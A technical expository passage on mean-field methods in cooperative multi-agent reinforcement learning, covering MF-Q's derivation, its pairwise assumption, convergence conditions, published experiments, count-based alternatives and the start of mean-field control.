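# Mean-field approximations in cooperative multi-agent learning, with their extensions to heterogeneous agents and to adversarial or uncertain conditions

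## Why many cooperating agents are hard to train

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to do well as a team. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a traffic signal or a generator on a power grid. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* that city traffic control can need hundreds or thousands of agents at once. Most research, however, still deals with small teams or short tasks. Mean-field approximations are one way to train larger teams. Each agent responds to a summary of the others, such as the share taking each action, instead of to every other agent separately.

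### States, actions and rewards

The basic set-up has a single agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its own position and that of the shelves), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The environment then moves to a new state, partly at random. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, from what the agent observes. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

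$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Many methods work through a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, aims at the Q-function of the best policy. It starts from a rough table of values and corrects one entry after each step:

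$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ a small learning rate. If the old entry is 5, the reward 1 and the best entry for the next state 6, then with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$ the target is 6.4 and the entry moves to 5.14. Policy-gradient methods use no table and adjust the policy's parameters directly, in a direction estimated from sampled rewards to raise $J$. With either approach, the agent has to explore. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule in which the agent takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with small probability $\epsilon$.

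In a team of $N$ agents, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the list of their choices is the joint action. The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024, revised September 2026) defines the cooperative case as one where all agents share a single reward. Mean-field work often writes that reward as an average of individual rewards, $\frac1N\sum_i r_i$. Dividing by $N$ does not change which policy is best for a fixed team, but it keeps the reward bounded as the team grows, which matters when $N$ goes to infinity.

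Real agents can rarely share everything they observe at every moment, so they usually rely on centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and all agents' actions, for instance to fit a joint Q-function $Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that evaluates the agents' choices. After training, each agent acts on its own observation alone, and the joint Q-function is no longer needed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams and describes it as a design principle that many algorithms share.

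### The number of joint actions

If each of $N$ agents has $k$ actions, the team has $k^N$ joint actions, and a table of joint Q-values needs an entry for each of them in every state. With 10 actions and 100 agents, that is $10^{100}$ entries per state.

Replacing the table with a neural network solves the storage problem. However, exploring joint actions and learning coordinated behaviour can still take a great deal of data and computation as $N$ grows (Carmona and Laurière, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Central training does not avoid this difficulty, because the joint Q-function takes all $N$ actions as input, and finding the best joint action means searching all $10^{100}$ joint actions unless the function has some special structure.

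The number of joint states grows in the same way when each agent has its own local state, and private observations make planning harder still. Amato reports that, in the worst case, the computation for exact planning over a finite horizon is polynomial in the size of the problem for one agent that sees the full state, but essentially doubly exponential for a team whose members see different things.

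### Other agents as noise

Even if the joint actions were manageable, each agent would still have to learn from a reward that depends on what all the agents do, and it could not easily tell whether a good result came from its own choice or another agent's. This is called the credit assignment problem.

A toy case gives the size of it. Each agent picks 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the shared reward is the number of 1s. One agent's choice moves the reward by exactly 1. The other $N-1$ coins add noise with variance $(N-1)/4$, so in a team of 101 the agent has to detect an effect of 1 behind noise with a standard deviation of 5. Estimating the effect with a standard error of one half takes 400 trials. In a team of 10,001 it takes 40,000. (Averaging the reward over the team doesn't help, since it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.)

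Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general result of this sort. They compared two ways of estimating one agent's gradient. One uses the joint Q-function, evaluated at whatever the other agents happened to do; the other uses a Q-function of the agent's own action, with everyone else's actions averaged out. The joint estimate has extra variance, of an order that rises linearly with the number of agents and with the square of how much a single agent's action can change the expected return. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the relation as

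$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i)\approx\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

where $\hat g_i$ is agent $i$'s gradient estimate and the two terms come from its own exploration and from that of its teammates. To hold the error constant, the batch of experience behind each update has to grow with $N$.

One established remedy subtracts a baseline, which is the value the agent could have expected given what the others did. Kuba and colleagues, who assume an exact Q-function, find that this reduces the noise from teammates but leaves a large variance from the agent's own exploration. Yang and Liu, however, hold that even with the baseline, the teammates' noise grows with $N$ and overwhelms the signal in large teams.

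Training can also fail when gradient estimates have low variance. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) contains a two-action example in which the probability that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents $N$, even as the variance decreases. Suppose the reward is 1 only when all the agents pick action 1, and each does so half the time. A team of 20 then gets a reward about once in a million trials, so nearly every gradient estimate is exactly zero, which keeps the variance low but gives no direction for improvement.

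The lower-variance estimate in Kuba and colleagues' comparison uses a Q-function that averages out the teammates, which is accurate only for their current policies. Those policies change as the teammates learn, so each agent faces a changing environment. This problem is called non-stationarity, and the standard convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the environment doesn't change. Exploration adds to the problem. If 100 agents each act at random 5% of the time, at least one of them does so on 99.4% of steps. As Geng and colleagues describe, central training stabilizes the environment because the algorithm has access to every agent's actions, but it brings back the exponentially large joint space.

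### An idea from physics

Physicists met a similar problem with magnets. In the Ising model each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1) and tends to line up with its neighbours. An exact account of $N$ spins requires a sum over $2^N$ arrangements. The mean-field approximation replaces every neighbour's spin by the average spin $m$, so that each spin responds to a steady field instead of a fluctuating crowd. The average then has to be consistent: spins that respond to $m$ must themselves average to $m$. With $z$ neighbours, coupling strength $J$ and temperature $T$ (in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1), the whole sum gives way to one equation,

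$$m=\tanh(zJm/T).$$

The approximation improves as the number of neighbours $z$ grows, because the average of many neighbours fluctuates less than the average of a few. With only two neighbours, it can be badly wrong. For a simple chain of spins, it predicts spontaneous magnetisation at low temperatures, but the exact solution has none at any temperature above absolute zero.

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) applies the mean-field idea from physics to learning agents, and one of its examples closely resembles a small magnet. Nine agents sit on a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap round. Each chooses up or down, and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 according to whether 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four neighbours make the same choice. The neighbours' choices can combine in 16 ways, but only the number of neighbours choosing up matters, and that number has five possible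 values. Unlike a spin in a magnet, which obeys a known law, an agent has to learn how to respond to its neighbours.

### Homogeneous, anonymous and exchangeable agents

A summary like "three of four neighbours chose up" can lose information, depending on how alike the agents are. Writers use three words to describe this likeness, not always consistently. The differences can be illustrated with three warehouse robots, A, B and C, each of which chooses the left or the right corridor.

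The robots are **homogeneous** if they are the same kind of machine. Amato calls agents homogeneous if they have the same possible actions and observations, while stricter definitions also require the same rewards and dynamics. Homogeneous robots can share parameters, which means all three train one network on their pooled experience, but homogeneity alone does not justify averaging their actions. Suppose the robots start in a row with B in the middle, so that B can collide with A or C, but A and C can never collide. Then A needs to know what B does, and knowing only that one of the other two went left is not enough.

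They are **anonymous** if each robot's reward and next state depend on the others only through how many take each action. If a corridor simply slows down with each extra robot in it, A needs only the number of others going left, which is 0, 1 or 2, instead of the four possible arrangements of B and C. This remains true if A is a fast machine and B a slow one, as long as a robot's speed affects no other robot. The reduction is trivial for three robots, but for 100 agents with ten actions each, it is from $10^{100}$ joint actions to about $4\times10^{12}$ sets of counts. That is still too many for a table, but the number now grows as a power of $N$ instead of exponentially, and a network can take the share of agents choosing each action as its input.

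The robots are **exchangeable** if any two of them can swap places without changing anyone's rewards or the dynamics. This in effect combines the other two properties, because all robots share one reward rule and one set of dynamics, and both depend on the other robots only through counts. Exchangeability permits the largest simplification, since one typical robot and the share of robots in each state describe the whole team. However, it is a property of the problem, and the best solution may still send interchangeable robots down different corridors.

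Carmona and Laurière add a condition of weak coupling, meaning that no single agent has much influence on the rest. A group of three robots doesn't meet this condition, because each robot makes up half of what either of the others has to respond to.

### Two constructions with one name

"Mean-field" has two meanings in this literature. In the one used by Yang and colleagues, all $N$ agents remain in the model, but each agent's Q-function $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ is replaced by $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$, where $\bar a_i$ is the mean action of agent $i$'s neighbours. The Q-function still depends on the full state $s$. *Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes this as a serious limitation, because every agent then needs access to a shared global state. Yang and colleagues also developed their theory for agents that each pursue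 their own reward, so it has to be extended before it applies to teams.

The other construction averages over states as well as actions and replaces the team with an infinite population. A representative agent interacts with the population's distribution $\mu$ over states. In the cooperative form, mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy $\pi$ for every agent. The distribution evolves by $\mu_{t+1}=\mathcal T(\mu_t,\pi)$ and becomes the state of the planner's problem. Simulation also takes less computation. According to Carmona and Laurière, evaluating every pairwise interaction takes order $N^2$ operations per step, compared with order $N$ when a fixed number of averages suffices. For 1,000 agents, that is roughly a million evaluations compared with some multiple of a thousand, though finding a good policy requires separate computation.

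A guarantee for averaging neighbours' actions does not carry over to the population version, or the reverse. Averaging can be inaccurate in a team of any size if outcomes depend on the mix of actions and not only on their average. The population version has an additional source of error because real teams are finite.

### Other ways to scale

Independent learning is the simplest alternative. Each agent runs a single-agent method as though it were alone, so it needs no joint table, but its teammates' changing behaviour may prevent convergence. However, Amato reports that methods which give each agent its own critic (a learned value function that estimates how good its actions are) are, under mild assumptions, theoretically equivalent to those with a central critic, and sometimes better in practice.

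Factored value functions keep training centralised but restrict the form of the joint Q-function. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write it as a sum with one term per agent. Each agent can then maximise its own term, so 100 agents with ten actions each need 1,000 evaluations instead of $10^{100}$. A successor, QMIX, allows any function of the agents' terms that never decreases when one of them increases. The restriction is a problem when actions interact. For example, no sum of separate terms can express that robot A should go left only when robot B does.

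Unlike a sum of separate terms, mean-field methods represent how agents interact, but they lose the sum's record of which agent did what. Methods for sparse networks can keep both by limiting each agent's attention to a few nearby agents, so they suit teams in which influence is local.

No approach is clearly best. Geng and colleagues, who reviewed about 120 papers from 2015 to 2024, list mean-field methods alongside central training, division into subteams and attention mechanisms (networks that learn which other agents to weigh most). They treat the balance between non-stationarity and the size of the joint space as an open research problem. Their survey includes a mean-field method for several types of agent, so Yang and Liu go too far when they rule out mean-field methods for mixed teams on the ground that these methods require homogeneous agents. Yang and Liu's own method trained up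 to 1,500 differing agents on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, in ten episodes or fewer on average, but it needs an engineering model that already specifies what an efficient state of the system looks like.

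## Replacing neighbours' actions with their average

Yang and colleagues' mean field Q-learning (MF-Q) simplifies agent $i$'s joint Q-function, $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, in two steps. The pairwise step writes the neighbours' influence as an average of separate effects, one per neighbour. The averaging step then replaces the neighbours' individual actions with their mean. The published error bound covers only the averaging step, but with discrete actions that step can be exact, and the error then comes from the pairwise step.

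### From the joint Q-function to the mean action

Let $\mathcal N(i)$ be the set of agent $i$'s neighbours and $n_i$ their number. The pairwise step assumes that

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}q_i(s,a_i,a_j),$$

where $q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$ is the value to agent $i$ of its own action combined with one neighbour's. Agents outside the neighbourhood drop out. The same function $q_i$ applies to every neighbour, so it makes no difference which neighbour did what. With ten actions, $q_i$ has 100 entries per state, however many agents there are. Yang and colleagues argue that distant agents still affect one another implicitly, through chains of neighbours.

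For averaging, each action is written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0s elsewhere. If the actions are left, right and wait, going left is $(1,0,0)$. Four neighbours that choose left, left, right and wait have the mean action $\bar a_i=(0.5,0.25,0.25)$, which lists the share taking each action. Each neighbour's action is the mean plus a fluctuation, $a_j=\bar a_i+\delta_j$. For a neighbour that goes left, $\delta_j=(0.5,-0.25,-0.25)$. The fluctuations of all the neighbours add up to zero because they are deviations from the mean action.

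Now suppose that $q_i$ extends to a smooth function of its last argument, so that it also has a value at in-between points such as $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$. Taylor's theorem expresses its value at $a_j$ through its value, slope and curvature near the mean. Leaving out $s$ and $a_i$, which stay fixed,

$$q(a_j)=q(\bar a)+\nabla q(\bar a)\cdot\delta_j+\tfrac12\,\delta_j^{\top}H_j\,\delta_j,$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $\bar a$ and $a_j$. The average over $n$ neighbours is

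$$\frac1n\sum_j q(a_j)=q(\bar a)+\nabla q(\bar a)\cdot\Big[\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\Big]+\frac1{2n}\sum_j\delta_j^{\top}H_j\,\delta_j .$$

The bracket is zero, so the slope has no effect. MF-Q drops the last term, the remainder, and keeps $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$.

If the gradient of $q$ has Lipschitz constant $M$, each term $\delta_j^{\top}H_j\delta_j$ in the remainder lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, so the error is at most $M$. A tighter bound is $\frac M2(1-\|\bar a\|^2)$, because the squared lengths of the fluctuations average exactly $1-\|\bar a\|^2$. This bound is zero when all the neighbours take the same action and $M/4$ when they split evenly between two actions, regardless of how many neighbours there are.

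The remainders of similar neighbours can't cancel if $q$ curves the same way everywhere, although Yang and colleagues expect them to cancel. For example, there could be two actions and $q(x)=x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is the first entry of the action vector. If half the neighbours take the first action, the pairwise average is 0.5, because half of them contribute 1 and the rest 0, but $q(\bar a)=0.25$. Adding neighbours doesn't shrink this gap if half of them still take the first action.

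### Why the pairwise step is the real approximation

The example's use of $x_1^2$ rather than $x_1$ in $q$ is arbitrary. Each real neighbour takes a single action, so only the values of $q$ at one-hot vectors matter, and there the two terms agree, since both are 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Replacing $x_1^2$ with $x_1$ removes the error.

The same repair works for every pairwise function. Let $e_d$ be the one-hot vector of action $d$. Since $a_j$ simply picks one value out of a list of $k$,

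$$q(a_j)=\sum_{d=1}^{k}a_{j,d}\,q(e_d)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac1n\sum_j q(a_j)=\sum_{d=1}^{k}\bar a_d\,q(e_d).$$

The pairwise average is exactly linear in the mean action, and any Q-function that is linear in the mean action is a pairwise average. The real assumption is therefore that each extra neighbour taking a given action changes the value by the same amount, whatever the other neighbours do.

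Many team tasks break this assumption. Suppose moving a crate earns a reward of 1 but requires a robot and both its neighbours to push, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.2 for pushing. If the robot pushes, the reward before the penalty is 0, 0 or 1 when none, one or both of its neighbours push. The least-squares line for these three values, weighted equally, gives −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. With one neighbour pushing, the fitted value of pushing is 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13, against 0 for resting, so the robot pushes even though the crate won't move.

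A neural network that takes $\bar a_i$ as input has no such restriction. The three cases correspond to the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, and a network can learn to output 0, 0 and 1. In practice, MF-Q trains this kind of network on observed mean actions, so it can represent more functions than its derivation allows.

The original derivation is still in use. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) applies it to a fully cooperative task with a shared reward. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) extends it to grouped agents, with pairwise terms within each group and weighted terms between groups. Its error bound has the same form as the original and also assumes the pairwise form.

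### The learning loop

An agent needs the mean action to choose its own action, but the mean action depends on what everyone chooses. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) describes this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. MF-Q gets round it by using the mean action from the previous step. One step of learning goes as follows:

1. Each agent draws an action from its policy, given the state and its neighbours' previous mean action.
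2. Each agent computes the new mean action $\bar a_i$ from what its neighbours have just chosen.
3. All the agents act, and each observes its reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Each agent updates its Q-function by

$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\alpha\,[r_i+\gamma v_i(s')].$$

Here $v_i(s')$ is agent $i$'s Q-value in the next state, averaged over its own policy and those of its neighbours. Single-agent Q-learning would use the maximum Q-value instead.

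The policy follows a Boltzmann rule, which favours better actions without excluding worse ones:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s,\bar a_i)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q_i(s,a,\bar a_i))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q_i(s,a',\bar a_i))}.$$

The constant $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. When it is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random, and when it is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action. Yang and colleagues print this formula with $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$, which cannot be right for positive $\beta$. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the printed version gives the better action a probability of 0.27, while a plus sign gives it 0.73. The minus sign probably comes from physics, where the Boltzmann formula gives low-energy states higher probability, but here higher values are better. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) uses a plus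 sign.

*Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) keeps the minus sign and also points out that relying on past mean actions can delay the agents' reactions to one another. In the simplest case, two agents try to match, but one starts by pointing up and the other down. Each copies the other's last action, so they swap directions, and at a low temperature they can keep swapping for a long time.

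The 3×3 grid of up-or-down agents illustrates the update. The game has no states and no future, so the rule shortens to $Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)$. An agent's table has ten entries, for two actions of its own and five possible shares of neighbours pointing up. In the published example, all four neighbours of one agent point down. The agent points down as well and earns 2. With $\alpha=0.1$, its entry for this case moves from 0.82 to

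$$0.82+0.1\times(2-0.82)=0.938.$$

(The paper gives 0.93, and has an up arrow where there should be a down arrow.) Each repetition moves the entry a tenth of the remaining distance towards 2, the largest reward in the game. The pairwise form happens to be exact here. If an agreeing neighbour counts as +2 and a disagreeing one as −2, the average over four neighbours equals the reward in all five cases (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2).

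For larger problems, MF-Q replaces the table with a neural network. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random batches of them to reduce the squared difference between $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$ and the target $r_i+\gamma v_i(s')$. A second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies $v_i$, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

The actor-critic version, MF-AC, keeps this network as the critic and adds another, the actor, which outputs the policy directly. The actor's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

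$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s)\;Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i),$$

so actions with high Q-values become more likely. Both versions assume that an agent can observe what its neighbours do, an assumption that later work relaxes.

### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that, in a game with finitely many states, MF-Q's values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. As is standard for Q-learning, the proof requires that every state-action pair occur infinitely often, that rewards stay bounded, and that the learning rate shrink at a suitable speed ($\alpha=1/t$ suffices). It also requires exploration to fade until every agent takes its best action.

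The demanding condition concerns stage games, the one-shot games that result from fixing a state and treating the agents' current Q-values as payoffs. Every stage game that comes up in training must have a Nash equilibrium that is either a global optimum, which gives every agent its highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, where an agent cannot gain by deviating and cannot lose when the others deviate.

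This condition comes from Nash Q-learning (Hu and Wellman, 2003), in which agents solve for an equilibrium at every update. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) calls the condition classical in that literature. It is meant to keep errors from growing. Single-agent Q-learning converges because each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, on average. In a general game, a tiny change in the payoffs can move the equilibrium and make the value jump. At a global optimum or a saddle point, the value changes by no more than the payoffs do. The agents must also consistently update at the corresponding equilibrium, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

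The condition is strong because it must hold for every set of Q-values the agents pass through, including early ones that are mostly noise. Suppose two agents with two actions each start with independent random payoffs. The chance that both get their highest payoff from the same joint action is one in four. For ten such agents, it is about one in $10^{27}$.

Agents that share a reward all do best under the same joint action, but they may not find it. Suppose the grid game is changed so that an agent pointing up gets double the usual reward, positive or negative. All nine agents then earn 4 each if they all point up and 2 each if they all point down. If all are pointing down and one switches, its reward drops from 2 to −4 and each neighbour's reward falls by 1. No agent gains by switching alone, even if the team shares one reward. All down is therefore an equilibrium, but it is neither a global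 optimum nor a saddle point, so the theorem does not apply to a team that settles there.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong and report that training appeared to converge without it. Their proof also places conflicting requirements on the temperature. The theorem's condition on exploration sends the temperature to zero, but the proposition used to show that the mean actions settle at a single point needs a high temperature. The proposition is stated for a "sufficiently low temperature $\beta$", but $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and the proposition's proof needs $T=1/\beta$ to exceed $K/2$, where $K$ limits how fast the Q-values change with the actions.

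The original grid game shows why this matters. If a share $p$ of the neighbours point up, pointing up is worth $4p-2$ and pointing down $2-4p$. The Q-values change at rate 4, which makes the threshold temperature 2. A share is self-consistent if agents that respond to it point up with the same probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(8p-4)/T)}.$$

Above $T=2$, the only solution is one half. Below $T=2$ there are two more, which at $T=1$ are about 98% up and 2% up. The mean action then has no unique point to converge to, and the proof contains no other argument for convergence in this range. The theorem also covers only tabular learning, not neural networks, and does not account for the error from the pairwise step.

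### What the experiments tested

The most clearly cooperative of the three experiments is the Gaussian squeeze. Each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's objective depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

The task is like that of traffic controllers who each release a few vehicles onto a main road, where too few leave the road underused and too many congest it. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with four other methods: independent Q-learning, two variants that raise the value of actions that have often led to high rewards, and an actor-critic method whose critic uses all the agents' actions. With 100 agents, all six did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, both mean-field methods found the optimal allocation after a few iterations, while the other four failed to learn at all.

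The 100-agent case is weak evidence about learning. The best total is about 445, which yields a reward of 423. A hundred agents choosing at random total about 450 on average and already earn about 98% of the maximum. Five hundred random agents total about 2,250, where the reward is practically zero. The larger teams therefore faced a different problem as well as a bigger one, because they had to find a narrow range of good totals when almost all others earn practically nothing.

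The squeeze task also does not test the pairwise step. Its reward is a bell-shaped function of the total, which a linear function cannot fit, and MF-Q succeeded with a nonlinear network. Giving the shared network a vector identifying each agent helped too. Without something to distinguish them, a thousand agents that each take their best action could all make the same choice. If they all chose 1, the team would earn 0.12, and if they all chose 0, it would earn nothing. Reaching the best total with only these two actions requires fewer than half the agents to choose 1.

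In the Ising experiment, 400 agents on a 20×20 grid chose up (+1) or down (−1), with the reward

$$r_i=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}a_i a_j,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards agreement. The agents did not know this formula and learned from rewards alone. For comparison, Yang and colleagues simulated the physical model with a standard Monte Carlo method, which flips spins at random with the probabilities that physics prescribes. They measured order by $|N_\uparrow-N_\downarrow|/N$, which is 1 when all spins agree and 0 when they split evenly. The curve of order against temperature was nearly the same for both methods, and order broke down at a temperature of about 1.2 in each. The gap between learned values and reward targets was larger around that point, where chance fluctuations dominate.

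MF-Q did better here than the mean-field equation from physics would. For a square grid, that equation predicts that order breaks down at a temperature of $4J$, where $J$ is the coupling strength, while the exact value is about $2.27J$. MF-Q probably does better because each agent responds to its four neighbours' latest actions, which fluctuate, rather than to one steady average. The reward is also a sum over pairs, so the pairwise step introduces no error. The result is good evidence that the learning loop works when its assumption holds.

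The third experiment was a battle between two armies of 64 agents on a grid. An agent earned 5 for a kill and 0.2 for attacking an enemy, and lost 0.1 for attacking an empty square or for being hit or killed, and 0.005 for each move. Each method trained for 2,000 rounds against itself and then fought the others for 2,000 rounds. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic method. Independent Q-learning performed far better than MF-AC, so the base method mattered too. Yang and colleagues found the same ranking with 8, 144 and 256 agents. They left out the method with a central critic because it cannot handle the number of agents changing as some die.

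Ma and colleagues repeated the battle with 64 agents a side. MF-Q again beat independent Q-learning, but it lost to two versions that weight neighbours unequally. It also transferred worst to larger battles, with 100 and 400 agents a side. Ma and colleagues argue that mean-field averaging shrinks the joint action space but leaves non-stationarity largely unsolved, so MF-Q needs retraining when the team grows. MF-Q showed the same weakness in a chase where 20 predators had to cooperate to surround 40 prey. The test used four and nine times as many of each.

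### Four workers in a diamond

The crate example shows that pairwise terms can mislead one agent. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) argues that they can also lead a whole team to the wrong plan. Its test case is a model of a business from *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020). Each worker chooses one of three actions: "self" benefits the worker, "group" benefits the organisation at the worker's expense, and "balance" does some of each. The organisation's financial health rises by one level if more workers choose group than self, or by two if everyone chooses group. It falls by one level if more choose self, and stays the same if the numbers are equal. Workers receive an individual reward, a group reward and a bonus that depends on the previous year's rewards.

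The objection uses an example in which four workers interact once, linked in a diamond (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1). The pairwise method gives each link its own term, made up of the two workers' individual rewards and a group reward that depends only on their two actions. Maximising the sum of the four terms gives two solutions, (self, group, group, group) and (group, self, self, group), each with a total reward of 12. When the group reward in each term depends on all four actions, the best plan is (self, balance, group, group), with a total of 13. The results differ because two workers' choices don't determine whether group actions outnumber self actions among all four. Agents can learn the better mix. In the 2020 experiments, four agents settled on two group actions, one balance and one self when the organisation was in good health.

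He et al. also tried a version closer to MF-Q, in which each worker responds to the mean action of its two neighbours. The equilibrium was (self, group, self, group), again worth 12. However, this calculation mixes several sources of error, because each worker still ignores the one across the diamond, and an equilibrium among workers with separate payoffs need not maximise the total.

### Counting actions instead

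The proposed alternative keeps the number of agents that take each action, a list of counts that He et al. call a configuration. For the joint action (self, self, group, group), the configuration is 2 self, 2 group and 0 balance. If the agents are anonymous, so that only the numbers matter, replacing the joint action with its configuration loses nothing and requires no pairwise assumption.

As with the warehouse robots, using counts keeps the problem manageable, and it works for agents' states too. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026), a table that lists each of $m$ agents separately grows like $S^m$, where $S$ is the number of local states, while a table based on counts grows like $m^S$. With five states and 100 agents, that is roughly $10^{70}$ against $10^{10}$, ignoring factors that both tables share.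 The saving depends on having few actions or states, since their number is now the exponent.

An agent that cannot see the others clearly has to work with probabilities for how many of them take each action, which it can calculate by adding one agent at a time. Suppose two neighbours each push the crate with probability one half. The count of pushers starts at 0. After the first neighbour is added, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the second, it is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An actor-critic method by He and colleagues uses this procedure, and its agents also maintain beliefs about one another's policies. The computation grows polynomially with the number of agents.

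They compared counts with mean actions in the business model, using teams of 27 to 100 agents and five patterns of links. Counts always led to the optimal policy. The mean-field versions did so only when every agent was linked to every other:

| Pattern of links | Mean-field value, 27 agents | Mean-field value, 100 agents | Share of the optimum, 100 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 3,180 | 11,910 | 100% |
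| Circle | 2,700 | 9,960 | 84% |
| Lattice | 2,820 | 9,450 | 79% |
| Star | 1,740 | 6,120 | 51% |
| Tree | 1,620 | 6,000 | 50% |

The mean-field versions learned in 43% fewer episodes on average. They did worst in the star and the tree, where many neighbourhoods contain only two agents.

These results are weaker evidence against averaging than they look. The rewards depended on everyone's actions, whatever the pattern of links. The count-based methods used all the agents' actions, but the mean-field methods averaged over linked agents only, so the comparison changed both the summary and the set of agents it covered. When the neighbourhood included everyone, the mean action did as well as counts. In the Ising experiment, the neighbourhoods also overlap across the whole grid, yet MF-Q works because a spin's reward depends on no spin beyond its four neighbours.

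### When a mean action is as good as a count

*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) calls the mean action a "single sufficient statistic", which would mean that nothing else about the other agents' actions matters. This is true if the agents are anonymous and the average covers a fixed number of them, including all those that affect the outcome. Multiplying the share of agents taking each action by the number of agents then gives the exact counts, and a sufficiently flexible network can represent any function of the counts whether its input is the shares or the counts themselves.

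If the number of neighbours varies, the shares are ambiguous. One pusher out of two and fifty out of a hundred both give 0.5, but only the fifty can move a crate that needs two pushers. Adding the number of neighbours as an input solves this. The ambiguity may partly explain why MF-Q has trouble with battles larger than those it trained on, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

The encoding of actions also matters. In the Gaussian squeeze, actions 0 and 9 have the same numerical average as 4 and 5, and that average is enough because only the total counts. In a task that rewards agents for choosing similar numbers, the average would hide the difference between these pairs, so the network would need the share of neighbours choosing each number.

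Finally, the network's input must be the average of the neighbours' actual actions, not their expected actions. With the two uncertain pushers, the expected share is 0.5, and a network that has learned the crate's value correctly returns 0 for that input. But a quarter of the time the two neighbours push together, so if the robot pushes too, the crate's expected value is 0.25. An agent that knows only the probabilities has to average the network's output over the possible counts. MF-Q's formula for $v_i(s')$ does this in principle, by taking an expectation over the neighbours' mean action.

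## Treating the population distribution as the state

Unlike MF-Q, mean-field control averages the agents' states as well as their actions. It assumes infinitely many agents so that the share of agents in each state changes predictably. The size of the decision problem then does not depend on the number of agents.

### An infinite team with one planner

*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem for exchangeable agents. Each agent has a state $x$, one of $S$ possibilities, and chooses one of $A$ actions. Its reward and next state depend on its own state and action, the distribution $\mu$ of agents over states, and the distribution $\nu$ of agents over actions. A planner observes $\mu$ and gives every agent the same policy $\pi(a\mid x,\mu)$, the probability that an agent in state $x$ takes action $a$.

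With infinitely many agents, these probabilities become exact shares. The action distribution at time $t$ is

$$\nu_t(a)=\sum_x \mu_t(x)\,\pi(a\mid x,\mu_t),$$

and the next state distribution is

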